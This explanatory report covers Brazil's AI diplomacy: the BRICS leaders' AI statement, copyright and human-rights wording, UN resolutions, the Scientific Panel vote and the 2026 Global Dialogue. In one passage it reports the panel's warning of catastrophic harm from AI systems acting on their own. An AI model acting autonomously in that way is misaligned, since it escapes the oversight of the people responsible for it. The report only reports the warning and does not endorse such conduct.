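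The leaders want "appropriate protection" of copyright against unauthorised use by AI, to prevent "exploitative data extraction" and allow for "fair remuneration mechanisms". They also ask for transparency about a model's inputs and outputs. This has long concerned Brazilian diplomats in Geneva at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents, copyright and related rights.

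Brazil set out its case there in December 2024, in a speech transcribed in the Centre on Knowledge Governance's *Brazil Urges Stronger Enforcement Mechanisms for AI and IP Rights*. The delegate argued that generative AI needs vast amounts of data, and that the most valuable data are copyrighted books, films and music. A company that trains on a work without permission may violate at least five of the author's rights, including the rights to control copying and to protect the work's integrity. The delegate said it would be "absurd" for AI companies to pay for energy, data centres and software but not for works. Unpaid authors would eventually produce less, and AI developers would run short of the new material they need.

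The delegate cited an estimate that musical authors would lose 27% of their royalties to generative AI by 2028. The estimate came from German and French societies that manage authors' rights, which have a stake in the result. Technology companies object that payment would hold back innovation, and the delegate replied that a single leading AI company can be worth 250 billion dollars. That is a fair answer to the largest companies, but a small laboratory in Recife or Addis Ababa would also need licences. Brazil's AI bill, which the Senate had approved two days earlier, partly meets the objection by exempting research organisations, museums and public archives that mine data for non-commercial purposes, though the exemption would not cover a local start-up selling a product.

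The delegate also recalled that G20 culture ministers, meeting under Brazil's presidency the month before, had called for payment to copyright holders and for transparency on AI's "inputs and outputs". The same pair of words appears in the BRICS statement, a clear case of diplomats carrying agreed language from one forum to the next, but the wording became softer. In Geneva, Brazil called it illegal not to pay and asked for a common global framework at WIPO. The BRICS leaders only leave room for payment, do not mention WIPO, and tie everything to "domestic legislation", so a government that does not want to make AI companies pay can accept the statement.

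### What the wording leaves open

Many of the other guidelines have a similar exit:

| Subject | What the leaders agreed | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Open source | To encourage its development | "in line with national policies and priorities" |
| AI for health, energy, farming and similar needs | To "seek to support" it | "in accordance with national laws and priorities" |
| Climate | AI should help to cut emissions | "in line with national priorities" |
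| Safety | Countries must address immediate and long-term risks | "in accordance with national policies and security considerations" |
| Data | Developing countries need access to good data | Subject to laws on privacy, intellectual property and national security |

The statement's wording is stronger than that of the G20's Maceió text. Developers must build AI systems with "rigorous respect" for the diversity of languages and cultures, where the Maceió text had "should seek to". But "must" mostly applies to AI systems, safeguards or standards. The leaders describe their own actions with "encourage", "seek" and "focus on". They pledge no money, set no deadline and create no body to follow up.

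BRICS officials had discussed an observatory to share good practice on AI. In *Bridging the AI Divide*, a chapter in a collection from the Brazilian think tank CEBRI, Mukherjee recommended a permanent scientific panel on AI based in the Global South. The leaders instead backed the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue that UN members were then negotiating, which was at least consistent with their objection to duplication.

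### Human rights and the Brazilian critics

Data Privacy Brasil, a data rights research organisation, compared the BRICS text with a statement on AI and human rights from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 42 governments that promotes rights on the internet. Rodrigues, Pigatto and Nóvoa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Focus*, found that the coalition put human rights and civil society participation first, while BRICS put sovereignty and development first. They date both texts to June, although BRICS leaders adopted theirs on 6 July. Not every coalition member signed its statement. Digital Watch's *AI governance efforts centre on human rights* (2025) counted 21 countries at the launch in Norway, and ICNL's *A Milestone for Human Rights in the Age of AI* (2025) later counted 24.

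The BRICS statement does not use the phrase "human rights". It refers instead to "fundamental rights", privacy, workers' rights and "the rights and interests of humanity". The difference matters most when the state itself does the harm. In the Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights (2025)*, governments describe the use of AI to suppress dissent and conduct unlawful surveillance, and call on each other not to develop or export systems for such purposes. BRICS leaders raise concerns about biased data, fraud and fake content, but not about government surveillance. Their guideline on disinformation uses Brazil's term "information integrity" and warns of "social unrest" and falling trust in public institutions, but does not mention freedom of expression.

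Elsewhere the contrast is weaker than Rodrigues and colleagues suggest. The coalition's signatories also want AI in local languages, equal access to technology and protection for artists' intellectual property, while BRICS leaders also ask for independent audits and human supervision. Rodrigues and colleagues credit BRICS with challenging the power of big technology companies, but the leaders' statement supports this only indirectly, through general remarks on competition and the warning about AGI. The coalition's commitments are hardly more binding, since its signatories often undertake to "explore", "encourage" or "promote".

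Brazil's best reply is that the two groups serve different purposes. Governments that already agree about rights can write a strong text without the others, whereas BRICS needed Iran, Saudi Arabia, China and Russia to agree to the whole text. Brazil also consulted civil society. According to BRICS Brasil, about 200 people prepared first drafts of recommendations in seven working groups, two of which covered AI.

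This explains the text's caution better than it explains the missing phrase. The same eleven governments could evidently accept the words, since their main declaration, issued the same day, promised to protect "democracy, human rights and fundamental freedoms for all", but they left them out of the AI statement.

The National Human Rights Council (CNDH), an official Brazilian body with its own rapporteurship on AI, sent the summit 18 proposals, the first of which was to base AI on internationally recognised human rights (CNDH, 2025). The leaders' text matches several of the others in general terms, including audits for bias, information integrity, digital education and limits on data centres' use of energy and water. It omits the proposed fund for climate-related AI, collective licensing for artists, collective bargaining over AI at work, the right to disconnect, and a permanent observatory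 with seats for unions, academics and civil society.

The council's note mentions the science ministers' declaration of 25 June, so it came at most eleven days before the summit, when the negotiators probably had little room left for changes. A statement of principles is also an unlikely place to found institutions, and the labour ministers had already launched an observatory on social protection. These reasons don't explain the omission of the council's last proposal, which warned about social scoring and about facial recognition, with its high error rates and racial bias. The statement covered only civilian AI, but it could still have included a sentence on police use of these technologies.

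### From Rio to New Delhi

Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba endorsed the AI statement at the summit, according to *Following historic agreements reached during the 17th Summit, the Brazilian Chairmanship* (D'Auria, 2025). They were three of the ten BRICS partner countries, a status below full membership. The BRICS leaders welcomed contributions to the guidelines, "particularly from other developing countries", and said they were open to revising them.

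India, the next chair, supported the statement at first. It led a meeting of BRICS foreign ministers in New York on 26 September 2025, and in their joint statement (BRICS, 2025) the ministers reaffirmed their commitment to implementing the Rio text. They welcomed the UN's decision the month before to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and looked forward to BRICS cooperation on capacity-building. Their paragraph on AI retains the Rio text's references to sovereignty and the central role of the UN, but omits those to open source, copyright and AGI.

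India also had plans for AI outside BRICS, where it could reach a much larger audience for its ideas. At the Rio summit, IBEF reports, Prime Minister Narendra Modi invited BRICS countries to an AI Impact Summit in India in 2026. That summit took place in February, and 91 countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). In it, they took note of a charter on access to AI resources, which India's Ministry of External Affairs describes as voluntary and non-binding.

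Consensus within BRICS became harder to reach. When foreign ministers met in New Delhi on 14 and 15 May 2026, divisions over the war in Iran prevented a joint statement, according to an Al Jazeera report quoted in the blog post *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026). India issued a chair's statement instead. The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026) reports that the statement covered AI's economic opportunities and the need for wider access to AI resources.

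The BRICS leaders agreed on a declaration in New Delhi on 12 September 2026. The summary 朱 (2026) wrote for Xinhua, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, has one sentence on AI, which says the leaders recognised its "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development. China takes the chair in 2027. It already has a China-BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Center, and Sun (2025) welcomed the Rio text in *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance*, published on Chinese state television's website. If China decides to revise the guidelines, Brazil will negotiate as an ordinary member.

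## Brazil on AI at the United Nations: resolutions, votes and capacity-building

At the UN, Brazil negotiates on AI as one of 193 members, usually together with the G77 and China, and does not have a chair's power over drafts. Between March 2024 and February 2026 the General Assembly took four main decisions on civilian AI, and Brazil opposed none of them. Members adopted three of the four without a vote, so there is no list of who was for or against. For the two resolutions of 2024, the lists of sponsors (the countries that put their names to a draft) give some idea of countries' positions.

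| Decision | Result | Brazil's part |
|---|---|---|
| 78/265, on safe AI for sustainable development, led by the United States (21 March 2024) | Adopted without a vote | Sponsor from the first draft |
| 78/311, on capacity-building, led by China (1 July 2024) | Adopted without a vote | Not among the 28 first sponsors; joined by the time of adoption |
| 79/325, on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue (26 August 2025) | Adopted without a vote | Took part through the G77 and China |
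| Appointment of the panel's members (12 February 2026) | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstentions | Neither against nor abstaining |

### An American resolution and a Chinese one

Brazil was one of the 55 original sponsors of *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a UN General Assembly resolution led by the United States. South Africa and the United Arab Emirates were also original sponsors, and China and India joined later. Of the eleven current BRICS members, only Russia and Iran never sponsored it.

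China followed in June with a draft on capacity-building, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela were the only Latin American countries among its 28 original sponsors. Brazil and more than a hundred other countries, including the United States, joined later, according to the UN General Assembly catalogue. This time India was the only current BRICS member that did not sponsor the draft.

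This order is weak evidence that Brazil preferred Washington, since the United States sponsored the Chinese text too. The wording did not change between the UN General Assembly draft of 25 June and the final resolution, so Brazil signed a finished text. If its diplomats influenced the wording, they did so in the informal talks beforehand. Brazil's two signatures fit the position that Celso Amorim, Lula's adviser, later took in public, which was to work with both powers without siding with either.

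### What capacity-building consists of

Most of the help listed in the Chinese-led resolution is about people: training courses, technical assistance, policy exchanges and research cooperation. Members also list joint laboratories and AI centres, which cost more, and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", the same condition that the G20's digital ministers attached two months later in Maceió. UN agencies are to help countries write national AI strategies.

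The list includes less about computing power. Members speak of wider access to infrastructure, but they did not name high-performance computing as something developing countries need help with until August 2025, when they settled the agenda of the Global Dialogue. Computing power is probably the hardest part to deliver, because a supercomputer needs electricity, maintenance and specialists for as long as anyone uses it, and then needs replacing, whereas a ministry can run a course once and benefit for years.

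The Assembly encourages funding but does not require it from anyone. It encourages developing countries to make the "necessary investments" in their own plans, and developed countries, "and those developing countries in a position to do so", to offer more help. It also encourages UN agencies to contribute within their existing resources. The resolution does not set a total or a formula for sharing the cost.

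Brazil could either receive or give help under that arrangement. It wants better access to computing power and technology, but it also has a national AI plan, strong public universities and a cooperation agency inside Itamaraty. Poorer members of the G77 could reasonably count it among the countries "in a position" to help.

### How the Panel and the Dialogue work

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members had agreed to create both bodies. They took another eleven months to settle the details, in talks led by Costa Rica and Spain that produced the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

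The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two can share a nationality or an employer. Each year they produce a summary report that should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, they can tell governments how strong the evidence is that a type of AI system causes harm, but they are not supposed to recommend a law against it.

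The Global Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Ministers have their own segment, and companies, researchers and civil society join the plenary. This format can accommodate both Mauro Vieira, who wants governments to decide, and Eugênio Garcia, who wants other groups to take part, because the meeting makes no decisions. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary afterwards. The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting will also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, which is the closest the process comes to a negotiated text.

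The agenda includes the protection of human rights, a phrase that Brazil accepted at the UN seven weeks after the BRICS leaders had left it out of their AI statement.

Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China at the adoption, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its core demands, above all capacity-building, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The flexibility is clearest in the paragraphs on funding. The UN secretariat has to support both bodies from existing resources, while states, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions, including for the travel of delegates from developing countries. Donors have to disclose these contributions, which makes their influence easier to spot, but poor countries may still depend on donors to attend.

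### Moretti's speech and the problem of voluntary money

Norberto Moretti spoke for Brazil at the launch of the Dialogue on 25 September 2025. In the text published by the Ministério das Relações Exteriores, he began by aligning Brazil with the G77 and China, and thanked Iraq and Kenya for making the group's views count in the negotiations. He then presented the BRICS leaders' statement as a forerunner of the UN's decision, saying that the leaders had wanted the UN at the core of AI governance and that the Dialogue had put this into practice. He invited all other UN members to endorse the statement.

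That was generous to the Dialogue, an annual two-day discussion with no power to make rules. Moretti also addressed what it still lacked. He wanted people from every relevant part of society in developing countries to take part, and he asked members to consider "innovative voluntary financing options for capacity-building". He also warned that ethical principles and regulation must keep AI from creating "new forms of structural dependency".

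The phrase about financing echoes the Global Digital Compact, in which members had asked the Secretary-General to work out such options, taking into account his AI advisory body's proposal for a global fund. By repeating the word "voluntary", Moretti accepted that the money would not come from members' compulsory dues. This was realistic, since rich countries were unlikely to agree to anything else. He did not announce a Brazilian contribution.

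Brazil already knew that governments may support an initiative without paying into its voluntary fund. Other countries had joined Brazil's initiative on climate information, but by July 2025 none of them had contributed money.

Moretti's request for money is also in tension with his warning about dependency. The donors with the most to give are the large AI companies and the two countries where most of them are based. Suppose a company gives a health ministry free use of its cloud service and trains the staff on it. The ministry gains skills, but its data and its employees' habits become tied to one supplier, and it may have trouble leaving when the free period ends. A pooled fund that let recipients choose their own suppliers would reduce this risk, but donors tend to like such funds less because they leave recipients less dependent.

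In February 2026, the G77 and China asked for more than Moretti did, calling for "affordable and sustainable financing", technology transfer and fair access to data (Group of 77, 2026). "Affordable" suggests that the financing would include cheap loans, which countries would have to repay, as well as grants.

### The American objection and the vote of February 2026

Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 people for the panel, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. The Assembly normally approves such lists without a vote, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for one. Its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights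 and humanitarian aid, rather than regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

She also complained that the selection was not transparent and said the United States would "not cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

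Replying for the G77 and China, Uruguay regretted the vote and argued that developing countries need impartial scientific advice to manage risks, write their own policies and gain "technological autonomy". This argument was based more on need than on law. Without such advice, a government with few AI specialists of its own has to rely on what companies and more powerful states tell it.

The complaint about the UN's mandate is weak. The UN Charter gives the organisation a role in economic and social cooperation, which the American list of core missions left out. Countries also cede no authority to the panel, because its reports must not be prescriptive. The United States had not forced a vote when the Assembly created the two bodies six months earlier, although that same morning it forced one on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it.

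The Assembly voted on the 40 names as a single list, and some supporters of the panel also had concerns. Ukraine abstained because the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, works for a large state-owned bank. Britain did not object to the list but urged the members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements.

The list passed by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Ukraine and Tunisia abstained. The official summary names only these four countries, so Brazil either voted in favour or was one of the 72 members that did not vote. Its support for the panel makes a vote in favour much more likely, but its membership of the G77 does not prove it, since Paraguay and Tunisia are also members.

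### The Brazilian on the panel

One of the UN panel's 40 members, Teresa Ludermir, is Brazilian. The United Nations' *Panel Members* describes her as a professor of artificial intelligence at the Federal University of Pernambuco who researches machine learning, neural networks and responsible AI. She sits on the panel as a scientist and does not speak for Itamaraty.

The panel's Brazilian member is a professor at a public university in Recife. The panel is geographically balanced by nationality, but several members from developing countries have built their careers abroad. The Senegalese member teaches at Princeton, the Iranian at Carnegie Mellon, the Egyptian in Zurich and the Nigerian in Canada, while the Ethiopian leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. They may know their home countries' problems very well. But if the aim is to include people who do AI research with the budgets and computers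 of a developing country, the Brazilian member is a better example than her nationality alone would suggest. Employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, companies that Brazilian officials complain about, also have seats.

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, co-chair the panel. Ressa has campaigned for information integrity, the theme Brazil brought to the G20.

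### Military AI

The UN resolutions on capacity-building and on the Panel and the Dialogue both apply only to the non-military domain, a limit as firm as the one the BRICS leaders set. The Panel can therefore assess an AI system that helps criminals break into a hospital's computers, but not one that selects targets for an army.

Brazil has discussed autonomous weapons in a separate forum, the Geneva talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2018 it joined Austria and Chile in proposing negotiations on a legally binding instrument to keep meaningful human control over the weapons' critical functions, chiefly selecting and attacking targets. A Brazilian diplomat, Flávio Soares Damico, later chaired the expert group where states discuss these weapons.

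Brazil proposed a weapons treaty with a specific limit on what machines may do. This was far more than it has asked for on civilian AI, where it has mostly sought representation, resources and respect for each country's right to make its own rules. The difference makes some sense, because a country can regulate the chatbots sold on its own market but not another country's weapons. However, the Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single military power can block a treaty.

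The separation does not always hold. At the Global Dialogue in July 2026, Iraq's communications minister said that AI must not become a tool for developing lethal weapons, although the subject was outside the meeting's mandate.

### Geneva, July 2026

The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July and drew delegations from 163 countries, with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The organisers received over 1,500 written contributions beforehand. Brazil's main request at the UN was capacity-building. TeleSíntese's *ONU inicia diálogo global sobre governança da IA* (2026) reports that governments named this as their top priority, while companies, academics and civil society put more weight on safety, transparency, accountability and human oversight.

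Uruguay again spoke for the Group of 77 and China, which includes Brazil (Group of 77, 2026). Several countries made points close to Brazil's in their own names, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Chad's minister objected that very few actors control AI's development. Indonesia's minister asked for access to computing, models in local languages and an "innovative voluntary financing mechanism", nearly the words Moretti had used the previous September. The Indonesian minister summarized her position as "capacity before compliance", meaning that poorer countries should get the means to use AI before anyone expects them to meet demanding rules.

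One panellist also recommended a Brazilian model for running such a process, the "São Paulo Principles", which are guidelines for including companies, researchers and civil society in decisions. The principles came from NETmundial, an internet governance process led by the Brazilian government and the country's Internet Steering Committee. Including these groups is an older tradition in Brazilian diplomacy than the BRICS language about the leading role of governments, and Garcia's position is closer to that tradition than Vieira's is.

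At the meeting, UN officials presented an expanded online catalogue of the UN's work on AI, with a page for training and fellowships. A UNESCO official said that only 87 of 623 initiatives involved more than one UN body. Tools and research products each numbered about 500, far more than training offerings. The catalogue makes it easier for civil servants in small countries to find what is on offer, but it does not fund additional courses or computers.

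Proposals for new money were few and general. A representative of the Inter-American Development Bank, from which Brazil can borrow, recommended blended finance, in which public lenders take on part of the risk to attract private investment in projects such as rural connections. This can work for a network with paying customers but is less suited to training regulators, which earns nobody a return. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, argued in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) that commitments needed financing and measurable progress. The resolutions Brazil has supported so far provide neither financing nor measurable progress.

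### Guterres's call for a framework on risk

A week before the Geneva meeting, the Scientific Panel had published a preliminary report, concluding that safeguards were not keeping up with the technology. According to UN Geneva's *AI Governance*, the experts also warned of "catastrophic harm" caused either by malicious users or by AI systems acting on their own. The panel had put extreme risks on the UN's agenda, though developing countries had defended it as a source of advice for their development.

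Guterres went further at a conference in Barbados on 23 November 2026, asking member states to develop, within a year, a globally inclusive multilateral framework for managing AI's risks, as Folha de S.Paulo's *Chefe da ONU pede acordo global para conter riscos da IA* (2026) reports. Observador's *Guterres quer mecanismo para limitar riscos da IA já no próximo ano* (2026) gives the deadline as the end of 2027. His term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

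Itamaraty would find it hard to reject the call, since it has demanded almost exactly this kind of multilateral, inclusive, UN-run process. It would be less comfortable with the emphasis on risk. Brazilian diplomats had faulted the Bletchley summit for neglecting development, and Moretti's speech did not mention catastrophic harm. Brazil could reasonably ask for capacity-building to be part of any framework, because a country without specialists cannot check whether a model is safe. It could also follow Indonesia and insist that capacity-building come first. That would be harder to defend if the panel is right, because a dangerous system built in California or Hangzhou could harm Brazil long before the country could test it.

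The second Global Dialogue will meet in New York in 2027, when its co-chairs are to look for common understandings among governments. The General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact during the session that opens that September. In that review, members can decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form, which gives the United States another opportunity to oppose them.
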